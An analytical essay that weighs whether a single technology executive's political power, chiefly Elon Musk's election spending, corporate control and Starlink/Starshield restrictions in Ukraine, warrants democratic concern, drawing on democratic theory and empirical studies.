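# Does the political power of a single technology executive warrant democratic concern?

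## What political power an executive can hold, and who can check it

The people who run large technology companies hold no elected office, but some of their decisions affect the public as widely as a government's. They can decide where a satellite network works during a war, which political posts hundreds of millions of people see, or what an AI system will refuse to do. People disagree about whether this is a problem for democracy, and their arguments involve two ideas. Unelected influence is the ability to shape public decisions, or outcomes that matter to the public, without holding elected office. Democratic accountability is the requirement that people with power over the public explain how they use it, and that bodies answerable to the public be able to overrule, sanction or remove them.

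Many unelected people and institutions have political influence, including central bankers, generals, trade unions, newspapers and churches, so the fact that nobody voted for an executive does little to show whether the executive's power warrants democratic concern. What the executive can do and who can stop it matter more. The source of the power also differs. Elected politicians appoint a central banker under a law that a parliament can rewrite, while a chief executive is appointed by a board that answers to shareholders.

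### Three kinds of power

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, such as a minister has over a department or a chief executive has over a company. An executive gains formal authority over the public only by taking a public role. The limits of that role can be unclear, as they were when Elon Musk worked in 2025 with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort inside the US government. Formal authority is usually the easiest kind of power to check, because people can identify the law or order that created it and who can revoke it.

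An executive can influence people who hold authority through donations, lobbying, advice and publicity, but the official still decides and can refuse. The largest recent example is Musk's spending on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Week's *Elon Musk* (2026) estimates that he spent about $450 million on Republican campaigns, more than any single donor had ever spent on a US election cycle. About $180 million of that went toward trying to defeat James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. Musk also attacked Talarico repeatedly on X, the social network he controls, where he has 241 million followers. Talarico won, which is good evidence that voters can defeat a very rich donor in a prominent race. It is much weaker evidence about other politicians, who now know what Musk might spend for or against them, because any effect on how they vote in office would not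 show up in an election result.

The remaining kind of power is control of something the public depends on, such as a communications network, a platform for news and argument, the software in cars on public roads, or an advanced AI model. The owner can change the software or the terms of access without persuading any official, and officials may learn of the change afterwards. The owner has more power when users have fewer alternatives. For example, an army with no second satellite network is far more exposed than a reader who can open another app.

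Some scholars think that corporate power has moved from influence towards control. At a February 2025 panel described in Boston University's *Beyond the Headlines*, the historian Quinn Slobodian argued that corporate power once worked through donations and advisory roles, whereas figures like Musk were taking executive control of systems that public institutions used to run. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, drew a similar contrast with Rockefeller and Ford, who shaped policy through lobbying and philanthropy. She called platforms like X "essential infrastructure for modern governance".

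The contrast is probably too sharp. At its height, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined most of the oil in the United States, and the public depended on it. The panel also met while Musk was working in government, and its argument combined two kinds of power that can exist separately, a temporary role inside the state and lasting ownership of a network. A president can end the role but cannot simply end the ownership. "Essential" also describes X less well than it describes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on a battlefield. Still, advising a government differs from running something it needs, and different checks apply to each.

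### The executives and their companies

Musk is chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. Tesla makes electric cars and the software that partly drives them. SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink and Starshield, a version of Starlink built for governments and armed forces. His other ventures include the brain-chip maker Neuralink and the tunnelling firm the Boring Company. Geo News' *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal* lists both as parts of an informal "Muskonomy".

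SpaceX now contains a rocket business, a satellite network that armies use, a social network and an AI developer. Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (2026). All three companies were private at the time of those deals, so Musk had no stock-market investors to win over.

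Most of Musk's wealth is in shares, whose prices change, so any figure for it needs a date. Bloomberg's index of billionaires put it above $900 billion on 3 December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). Two days earlier, Forbes had put it at $890 billion, $513 billion more than second-placed Jeff Bezos of Amazon, in a ranking reproduced in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). When SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June, Bloomberg's estimate rose from $696 billion to $1.32 trillion in six days, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Is Nearly a Third of the Way* (2026) reported. By early August it was back to about $684 billion, after SpaceX's share price fell 46 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's Wealth Plunges By Over $600 Billion*.

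These swings in wealth hardly affect Musk's ability to spend on elections. The $450 million he spent on the midterms is about a twentieth of one percent of an $890 billion fortune, the same proportion as $100 for a household worth $200,000. His control of the companies depends more on shareholder votes than on wealth. He owns about 45 percent of SpaceX but controls more than 80 percent of its votes, through shares that carry several votes each. He controls only about a fifth of the votes at Tesla.

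Three other executives serve as comparisons. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

### The main checks and their reach

Voters can remove an official who favours an executive, but not the executive. The legislature they elect can tax, require licences, ban a product, summon witnesses or restrict what a single company may own. The Week reports that after the Texas race Kendall Scudder, chair of the state's Democratic Party, warned that "retribution" was coming. But the US Constitution protects everyone, including executives, by forbidding Congress and the states to pass a law that punishes a named person without trial. A legislature that wants to restrain Musk therefore has to write a general rule and accept its effects on others. Starlink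 and X also serve people in many countries whose votes don't affect US law, though a large market can impose its own conditions. The European Union does this with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

Courts can order a company to stop a practice, pay money or hand over documents, and a chief executive who ignores a court order risks further penalties. But judges can act only when someone brings a case. The claimant must show a legal wrong and usually that it harmed them, and much of what worries critics of technology executives is lawful. No general rule in the United States bars someone from owning a social network and promoting their own opinions on it. Section 230, a US law of 1996, also shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post. At the Boston University panel, Amazeen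 called it a significant reason why platform owners had gained so much power.

Regulators are specialist agencies that apply the law to an industry day to day. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and can require recalls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. In Britain, Ofcom regulates communications and enforces the Online Safety Act. Such agencies have expertise that legislatures and courts lack, and they can act without waiting for a lawsuit. But each covers a particular product or risk, and none is responsible for judging whether one person's cars, rockets, satellites and social network add up to too much political power. Competition authorities come closest, but they mostly look at markets. A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, a problem known as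 regulatory capture.

Inside a company, the board can dismiss a chief executive or refuse a plan, and shareholders can vote against it. The attempt to merge Tesla and SpaceX recently tested these checks. On 20 October 2026 Musk called a combination "a good idea" and said that both boards had formed special committees to explore it. The boards kept Musk off the committees because of his conflicts of interest. A deal also needed votes from more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, so unvoted shares would count against it. Musk called this "quite a high hurdle". At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December the chair, Robyn Denholm, said the two sides were still working through the terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Four days later the companies ended the talks. The committees could not agree on terms, including what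 each business was worth, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and Tesla's shares fell more than 11 percent that morning.

So within weeks, directors and investors limited what Musk could do on a $3.5 trillion transaction that he had publicly favoured. But they were protecting the price. Nothing in the process required anyone to consider whether the public would be better or worse off with Tesla, Starlink and X in one company, and the same committees might well have approved the deal if the valuations had matched. This check is strong when shareholders' interests happen to coincide with the public's, weak when they don't, and weaker still when the chief executive holds most of the votes.

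Competition lets customers leave and lets rivals organise. It is one form of what political scientists call countervailing power, which is organised opposition that limits a powerful actor and can come from rival firms, donors, courts, the press or the state. The state can also apply it as a customer. Geo News notes that SpaceX holds billions of dollars in contracts with NASA and the US Department of Defense. A buyer of that size can bargain hard if another supplier exists, but if none does, the government depends on the company. Governments can respond by building an alternative, but this takes years and requires them to stay united in the meantime. Slobodian worried in 2025 that Musk's dealings with the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and Starlink's military uses could undermine the European Union's effort to build its own satellite network, Iris.

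The press supplies information that most of the other checks need, though it cannot order anyone to act. A legislator who has never heard of a decision will not hold a hearing on it. Reporters in turn rely on people inside institutions who are willing to talk. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation and sits on the board of the charity Whistleblower Aid, told the same panel that the charity was receiving more and more reports from career civil servants about changes to government systems, but she gave no numbers. Technology executives are particularly difficult for the press to check because some of them own the channels through which reporting reaches its readers.

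### Why regulation usually trails a new technology

A regulator's first difficulty is that it knows less than the company about how a product works, how often it fails and what the company plans to release next. The agency relies on the reports the law requires and on what it can learn from complaints, accidents and formal demands for documents. The problem is worse with software, because a company can change a product overnight in millions of cars or phones, and an investigator may be studying a version that is no longer in use.

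Staffing also constrains agencies, because legislatures set their budgets and the engineers an agency most needs can usually earn far more at the companies it oversees. Governments' own technology is often old as well. Donovan pointed out that many US agencies still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and called the infrastructure "incredibly fragile". The remark suggests how far public bodies can lag behind the firms they deal with, but it is about payroll and records systems and does not show that safety regulators lack skill.

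Due process slows government action by design. Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and answer the serious ones, and affected companies can then sue. To penalise a single firm, it has to gather evidence and hear the firm's reply. Defenders of these steps argue, with good reason, that without them an official could use a licence or a recall to punish a critic of the government. The drawback is that a rule may take years, while a product can reach a hundred million users in months.

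The laws are also old. Congress passed Section 230 before Facebook or Twitter existed, and for decades regulators wrote vehicle safety rules assuming a human would be driving. An agency can try to extend an old law to a new product, but this has become riskier in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

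David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Acting early may not solve the problem, because an early rule may target the wrong danger.

Whether a regulator's delay mainly affects the company or the public depends on how the law is set up. A company needs a licence before it launches a commercial rocket from the United States, so a slow regulator holds up the launch. Car makers certify their own vehicles and sell them before NHTSA steps in, which leaves the public exposed to risk if the agency is slow. Slow regulation is therefore sometimes behind both executives' complaints about sluggish agencies and campaigners' complaints about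 reckless companies.

### Comparing one case with another

A satellite network, a campaign donation and a chatbot are very different things, but they can be compared as exercises of power by asking who made the decision, who could overrule it, and how long any correction took.

It is often hard to tell who made a decision. A famous chief executive attracts credit and blame for choices that engineers, boards or government customers made, and companies do not always disclose who gave an instruction. It can also be unclear who could overrule the decision, because some powers that exist on paper cannot be used in time. A parliament can in principle legislate against almost anything, but this is little help to people whom the decision affects immediately.

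How long a correction takes depends on the starting point. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, in 1890. The federal government sued to break up Standard Oil under it in 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up in 1911. That was five years after the lawsuit, twenty-one after the law, and longer still after Rockefeller's company came to dominate refining. Counting from when a decision took effect is fairest to the people it affected, though it can be unfair to a regulator who learned of the problem late. Sometimes an executive reverses a decision after an outcry. This may end the harm as quickly as outside action would, or more quickly, but the same executive can still change the decision back.

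## The arguments for and against democratic concern

Critics of technology executives often go straight from an alarming example to the conclusion that democracy is in danger. Their argument depends on two moral premises and two factual ones, and examples can test only the factual ones.

1. **Moral.** Citizens should have a roughly equal chance to influence the decisions that bind them all, and any large inequality in that influence needs a justification.
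2. **Moral.** Nobody should have the power to interfere at will in other people's important interests, even if they use it kindly or never use it.
3. **Factual.** Some technology executives can personally shape public decisions, or outcomes that matter to the public, far more than ordinary citizens can.
4. **Factual.** Bodies answerable to the public often cannot overrule these executives, or cannot do so before a decision has had its effect.

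The conclusion is that the executives' power warrants democratic concern, meaning that the public has good reason to examine it and consider limits. Premises 1 and 3 are enough for a complaint about inequality, even if every check on that power works. Premises 2, 3 and 4 support a complaint about domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will. Worries about a very large donor are mostly about inequality, while those about the sole supplier of a vital service are mostly about domination.

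### The moral premises

Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), started from the idea that everyone's interests count equally and that no group of adults is so much wiser that it should rule the rest. He concluded that citizens need not only equal votes but also a real opportunity to put their views forward, a chance to learn about the choices, and control over which questions come up for decision. Technology executives have little effect on how votes are counted, but they can affect the other three conditions. The owner of a social network influences what people learn, and the owner of a satellite network may settle a question that never reaches a parliament.

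Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that it isn't enough for powerful people to mean well. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone tends to favour their own interests and misunderstand lives unlike their own. If a few people have much more say, the rest can see that their own judgement counts for less. Giving people an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can recognise.

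Neither philosopher required identical influence, which would be impossible because some people argue better or care more. In The Monkey Cage's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens suggested that a country's claim to be a democracy becomes doubtful if it ignores the wishes of most citizens most of the time. This threshold is hard for critics to meet, and one executive could have far too much influence on an important matter without bringing a country close to it.

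The idea of domination comes from the republican tradition in political theory, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he pointed out that a slave with a gentle master may never suffer interference but still lives at the master's mercy and has reason to flatter him. Pettit did not object to all power. A tax collector who must follow laws that citizens control can take people's money without dominating them.

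Pettit thought that merely declining to provide a service could interfere with someone, and gave the example of a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. By that standard, an owner can dominate customers who badly need a service and have nowhere else to get it.

### How business and wealth become political power

Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) how companies can have political power without lobbying. In a market economy, managers decide where to build factories, how many people to hire and which technologies to develop. Elected governments depend on those decisions because voters punish them for unemployment. But governments usually can't order a company to invest, so they have to offer inducements such as subsidies, contracts or light regulation. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. A company doesn't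 need to make a threat, because officials can work out what would happen if it took its investment elsewhere.

Lindblom wrote about business as a whole, where most individual owners were replaceable. His argument applies to a single executive when a government relies on that executive's company for something it can't soon buy elsewhere. In Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, the economist Luigi Zingales described Musk's approach as treating infrastructure as power and said, "Whoever owns the infrastructure sets the rule." This is too strong as a general rule, because private companies have owned railways and electricity grids for more than a century while governments set many of their prices and obligations.

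Jeffrey Winters, in *Oligarchy* (2011), defined oligarchs as people who control fortunes big enough to use in defending their own wealth and position. Where the state reliably protects property, they don't need private armies and instead hire lawyers, accountants and lobbyists, mainly to keep their taxes low. Winters thought that such an oligarchy could coexist with free elections, because voters can decide many questions while the very rich prevail on those that threaten their fortunes. The theory fits Musk only partly. It explains his means of intervening in politics better than his aims, since his campaigning on immigration and European politics goes well beyond defending his wealth.

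### Gilens and Page's test of who gets their way

In 2014 Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to measure whose preferences the US government follows. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the median income and people at the ninetieth percentile, compared the number of powerful interest groups for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. They then used one statistical model to estimate the influence of median-income people, high-income people and interest groups, each with the other two held constant.

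On its own, middle-income opinion predicted policy reasonably well, with a coefficient of 0.64. In a model that also included affluent opinion and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for affluent opinion and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. A proposal that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, compared with about 45 percent for one that four in five supported. For middle-income people, the chance stayed near 30 percent whether few or many of them were in favour.

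The main reply is that the two income groups usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the same 1,779 proposals. On the remaining 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times and the middle 87 times, a split of 53 to 47 percent that chance could easily produce. Some of the affluent victories were liberal ones, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. In *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, Winship likewise objected to writers who had cited Gilens and Page as proof that America is an oligarchy, and added that neither group's preferences were closely related to what the government did. All three influences in the original model together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in which proposals succeeded.

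The 53–47 count slightly overstates the middle class's influence. Most proposals fail regardless of who supports them, so a group can win often just by opposing change. Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016) notes that Gilens had raised this status quo bias in his book. In 67 of its 87 wins, the middle class opposed a proposal that failed. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent wanted, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle class wanted. So the affluent probably had an advantage, though a much smaller one than the original coefficients suggest.

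Gilens and Page had already accepted that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but they called this "democracy by coincidence" because it lasts only as long as richer people happen to agree. This is a fair answer in principle, since Premise 1 is about influence. But when two groups agree nine times in ten, it is hard to determine with any statistical model which group officials were responding to.

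The study's bigger limitation for judging technology executives is that it contains almost no one like them. A household at the ninetieth percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens, in *Affluence & Influence*, said he used this group because he lacked enough data on the truly rich, and the Heritage Foundation (2017) listed the same gap among its reasons for rejecting the claim that inequality buys political power. Gilens and Page thought the very rich probably had even more influence. They cited a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2 percent of earners were much closer to those of the top tenth than to the average person's. The survey is some evidence of what rich people want, but little evidence of whether they get it. The data also end in 2002, before super PACs or large social networks existed. The study moderately supports premise 3 as a claim about a class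 of people, but hardly supports it as a claim about one person.

### Objections about rivals, rights and elections

Pluralists think that power in a democracy is spread among many competing groups. They deny premise 4, because rivals can stop an executive where officials cannot, and they doubt that anyone's influence is as great as premise 3 requires. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic would contain so many factions that no single one could easily dominate. Dahl himself provided the classic modern evidence in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different people influenced urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and that wealth did not bring influence over all three. People with little money might instead draw influence from votes, expertise or popularity.

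Dahl called these inequalities "dispersed", as opposed to cumulative ones, where the same people have every advantage. Musk has a fortune, an audience, access to a president and control of networks that governments use, so by this test his power looks much more cumulative than anything Dahl found in New Haven.

Musk has made a pluralist argument of his own. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release, because competitors "can keep each other honest". He also said that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Rivals often have expertise that officials lack, and a motive to find faults. But they have little reason to object to something that benefits them all, such as weak liability rules. Gilens and Page found that the balance of interest groups on an issue had almost no correlation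 (0.04) with what average citizens wanted, which is evidence against the idea that competing interests will add up to the public interest.

Competition may also fail to solve the political problem. The Economist's *How worried should you be about Elon Musk’s superpowers?*, an October 2022 editorial, found no commercial case against Musk, since neither Starlink nor Twitter nor SpaceX's launch business was a monopoly. The editorial still called it "worrying that one man can choose" who gets internet access anywhere on Earth.

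A second objection, which limits premise 1, is that executives are citizens too, with rights to speak and to use their property. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent campaign spending and rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to give others a greater relative voice. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people acquire their holdings through fair exchanges, the resulting inequality wrongs nobody. On this view, the public has no claim to an equal share of an executive's influence.

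This objection is a much stronger defense of Musk's right to express opinions than of his control over essential services. His right to argue for a candidate doesn't show that he should be able to decide alone whether an army can communicate. Owners of essential services have long had duties as well as rights. American law, for example, required railways and telephone companies to serve customers on non-discriminatory terms. People can also worry about a lawful use of power without wanting to ban it.

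Others point out that many officials are unelected. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, posted on X about protecting democracy, Musk replied by asking whether the people shouldn't elect someone in her position, as Hungarian Conservative's *Elon Musk Humiliates Von der Leyen over EU Democracy* recounts. The question was reasonable, but elected national leaders nominate the Commission's president, and the European Parliament votes on the nominee and can dismiss the whole Commission. American federal judges, who serve for life, are a stronger example, but even they usually publish their reasons, and Congress can rewrite most of the statutes they interpret.

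The comparison does little to weaken the numbered argument, because none of its premises requires power to come from an election. Premises 2 and 4 apply equally to an official whom nobody can restrain.

### Objections about benefits, the state and institutions

Some defenders could grant all four premises and still think that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The historian Peter Swanepoel, writing for the South African website Daily Friend, credits Tesla with making the whole car industry take electric vehicles seriously. He argues that SpaceX cut the cost of reaching orbit because it could tolerate visible failures that would have been politically damaging for a public agency. Starlink has connected places that cable and mobile networks served badly. These benefits are large, and any fair assessment has to include them.

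Swanepoel also asks whether Musk was indispensable. Better batteries and climate policy were already pushing carmakers towards electric vehicles, and NASA had explored reusable rockets before SpaceX existed. If others would have made the same advances later, the benefit to weigh against Musk's power is the time gained, which could still be worth a lot. It is harder for defenders to show that the benefits required so much personal control. Musk told The Economist that he needs this control at SpaceX because investors who care about quarterly profits would punish spending on a Mars base. That is a plausible reason to insulate him from shareholders, but it doesn't explain why he should also be insulated from the public.

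Another defence is that private power protects people from the state, which has police, prisons and an army. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that economic power in private hands offsets political power, and that dissenters need only find a few rich people willing to fund them. If officials could overrule every owner, nobody would have the means to oppose a bad government. On this view, premise 4 partly describes a safeguard. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a recent example of a company resisting the state.

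I think this is the most serious objection, because governments have done far more harm to their citizens than companies have.

But an owner's ability to limit the state's power depends on their independence from it. An executive who relies on government contracts, or who funds the governing party, adds to the state's power more than they limit it. And for someone whose livelihood or safety depends on a private network, its owner may be the power that needs checking. Pettit would have courts and legislatures restrain companies, and constitutional rights restrain legislatures.

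In the last objection, Swanepoel accepts the premises of the case for concern but disputes its focus on one executive. He argues that governments came to depend on private systems without making rules for the resulting power, and that Musk simply operates within this arrangement more visibly than most. He warns against regulating individuals for their temperament or opinions. Musk made a related point when The Economist's interviewer said people worried that a very small group was shaping the world. He replied, "When wasn't that the case?" and noted that founders also control Alphabet and Meta.

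This is largely right as a guide to remedies. If Musk sold everything to someone milder, the buyer would have the same powers. Swanepoel's own suggestions are general rules, such as treating communications networks in war zones as regulated utilities, or separating ownership of a vital system from the power to switch it off. But weak institutions only make personal discretion possible, and how that discretion is used depends on the person. Musk's historical point, that the problem is old, is not a reason to dismiss it.

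### What executives have said about democracy

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, wrote in his 2009 Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." The bank bailouts of the recent financial crisis had convinced him that voters would never choose free markets. He complained that welfare recipients and women, whose right to vote had expanded since 1920, were difficult for libertarians to win over. He proposed escaping politics through the internet, space travel and settlements at sea. After readers objected, he added that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

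Thiel defined politics as interfering with other people's lives without their consent. This is close to Pettit's worry, but Thiel applied it only to governments and did not consider whether the owners of his new technologies might also interfere in this way. Yet in 2016 he endorsed Donald Trump at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him, according to Chait's *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (2016).

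Musk's statements are harder to reconcile. He once supported direct democracy and expected Mars to have it, according to the Wikipedia article *Views of Elon Musk*. On 4 July 2026 the science fiction author Devon Eriksen urged him on X to "wise up and abandon classical liberalism", arguing that letting "takers" vote would ruin the country and that "universal suffrage leads to universal suffering". Musk answered, "I have wised up." Futrelle (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Mortal Threat to Democracy*, treats this as a turn against self-government. It may have been, but the reply doesn't show which of Eriksen's claims Musk accepted, or whether he wants to take the vote from anyone. Later that month, when The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, described classical liberalism as limited government and individual freedom, Musk said he agreed with it.

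By October Musk was presenting himself as democracy's defender. Four days before the midterms, *Elon Musk warns 2028 Democratic sweep could mean "end of democracy"* (Commander, 2026) reported a post in which he predicted the consequences of Democrats winning the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2028. He wrote that they would create new states, legalise illegal immigrants and enlarge the Supreme Court, leaving America a permanent one-party state. He urged people to vote for Republican senators to prevent this. So he was at least appealing to voters and to the value of democracy, although he had made a similar prediction about the 2024 election.

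Beddoes also asked Musk why he should be able to shape politics in Europe, where he doesn't live. He said he thought of "the West collectively". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* reports that he took his quarter of a billion followers as a sign that more people like him than don't. But people follow accounts they dislike, and followers cannot remove him.

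If premise 2 is right, these statements matter less than they seem to, because even a sincere democrat with sole control of a vital network would have the public at their mercy. The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reject this view. They argue that people's freedom depends on the probability of interference, so a powerful person who is very unlikely to interfere reduces it only slightly. On their view, what executives say about democracy is evidence of how they are likely to use their power.

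Even then it is weak evidence, since people change their minds and companies get new owners. In the July interview, Musk said he "got carried away, frankly" in his earlier political work, yet he set a spending record in that year's midterms.

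## Starlink and Starshield in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends daily on a network that one executive's company runs, and nobody else can yet supply the same service on the same scale. If a technology executive dominates anyone in Pettit's sense, this is a likely case. But the US government pays for part of the service, and may itself have ordered the most damaging restriction so far.

### How an operator can limit service

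Starlink and Starshield both run on thousands of SpaceX satellites in low orbit, but SpaceX licenses Starshield to the US government, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* explains. Each user has a terminal, a flat antenna that finds its position by GPS and reports it to the network. SpaceX can use these positions to restrict service.

The simplest way to restrict Starlink service is by area, which engineers call geofencing. SpaceX divides the Earth's surface into hexagonal cells and aims its satellites' beams at them, so a terminal in a cell that SpaceX has not activated gets no connection. This method is crude in a war because a cell can contain both armies and the front line moves. In autumn 2022, some Ukrainian units lost their connection as they advanced into newly retaken land.

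SpaceX can also control service to individual terminals. Each has an identity number linked to an account, so the company can block a stolen terminal or serve only those on an approved list.

Under a speed limit, the software disconnects any terminal moving faster than a set speed. Terminals in trenches and command posts stay online, but those on fast drones lose service, so a speed limit would suit someone who wanted to curb Ukraine's strikes without ending its communications. The software can't distinguish a drone on its way to an ammunition depot from one protecting a power station.

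Any satellite internet operator needs to be able to cut off service to particular areas and terminals for routine reasons. Governments license satellite internet country by country, sanctions forbid service in some places, and thieves steal terminals. SpaceX therefore can't simply remove these controls, and any remedy has to address who may use them and who learns of their use.

### From donated terminals to military contracts

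Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT, a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink. Musk replied the same day that the service was active in Ukraine, and the first terminals arrived within days.

Outside funders paid for much of Ukraine's Starlink network, although Musk often gets credit for donating it. In a September 2022 letter to the Pentagon, which CNN obtained, SpaceX said that Ukraine had about 20,000 terminals and that the United States, Poland and other outside funders had fully or partly paid for 85 percent of them. SpaceX had paid most of the cost of the connections. It asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, at nearly $400 million for the following year. After a public outcry,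 Musk said SpaceX would keep paying.

That same September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying he had mistakenly thought that Musk set the policy on the night of the attack, whereas Musk now said that it was already in place and the Ukrainians had not known.

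The correction makes a moral difference, since declining to extend a service differs from withdrawing it during an attack. But it relies largely on Musk's own later account, and in either version he decided whether Ukraine could use the network for this attack. He later said that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to provide it. If so, Washington could have overruled him within hours, though there is no public evidence that it tried.

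A second episode from 2022 would be more serious, if the reporting is right, because Musk would have withdrawn a working service in the middle of an offensive. In July 2025 Joey Roulette and colleagues at Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were pushing Russian forces back. Staff reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals, troops lost their drone surveillance, and artillery units struggled to aim. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. The claim rests on anonymous sources and became public almost three years after the alleged order.

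In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because SpaceX had never intended the service as a weapon.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret. By late 2024, according to Bloomberg, it had arranged Starshield access for about 3,000 terminals there, a small share of the total. Starshield was supposed to reduce dependence on Musk's discretion. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote that one purpose of buying it was to give the military more reliable, government-controlled communications.

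In early 2026 SpaceX used its controls in Ukraine's favour. Russian units had obtained Starlink terminals through smugglers and were fixing them to attack drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, asked SpaceX for help in late January. The company imposed a speed limit on moving terminals in Ukraine and then, in early February, restricted service to terminals on an approved list, which cut off the Russians' unregistered ones. The changes took roughly a week. SpaceX had therefore already used a speed limit over Ukraine eight months before the one that disrupted Ukraine's own drones.

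### October 2026

Overnight on Tuesday 13 October, Ukrainian terminals on fast-moving vehicles and drones began losing their connection without warning. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, and CBS News reported that drones stopped in mid-flight and fell. Nine senators wrote in a letter, reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector* (2026), that Ukrainian military tests the next day reportedly found that the connection failed above about 63 miles per hour (roughly 100 km/h), while SpaceX reportedly acknowledged a limit of 100 miles per hour (160 km/h). Those figures would fit a mix-up between kilometres and miles, though nobody has confirmed one. By 15 October the terminals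 worked again at speeds of up to 160 km/h.

*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that the speed limit on drones using Starshield was half the previous speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. Ukrainian pilots use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to hit depots and command posts up to 125 miles behind the front. An interceptor loses contact with its operator above the limit, so it can't fly fast enough to catch the jet-powered drones.

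On 24 October Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) announced that its monitoring systems again showed stable connections above 400 km/h, so the equipment could evidently work at high speeds. The restriction had lasted eleven days. President Volodymyr Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and President Trump for their help.

Less than three weeks later, the restriction was apparently back. On 12 November Zelensky said a limit of 161 km/h had affected units along the front and in occupied areas for several days. SpaceX told Axios it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). Zelensky said the company had blamed any connection problems on "some kind of technical issue", an explanation he did not believe.

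His doubt is reasonable, because a fault would not normally begin at a round 100 miles per hour or follow a front line. But the description of the pattern comes from Ukraine's military, and SpaceX's network logs would be much better evidence. Zelensky said in an interview on 24 November that the limits remained, according to NV's summary, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*. On 2 December, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that NATO could not tell who had set them.

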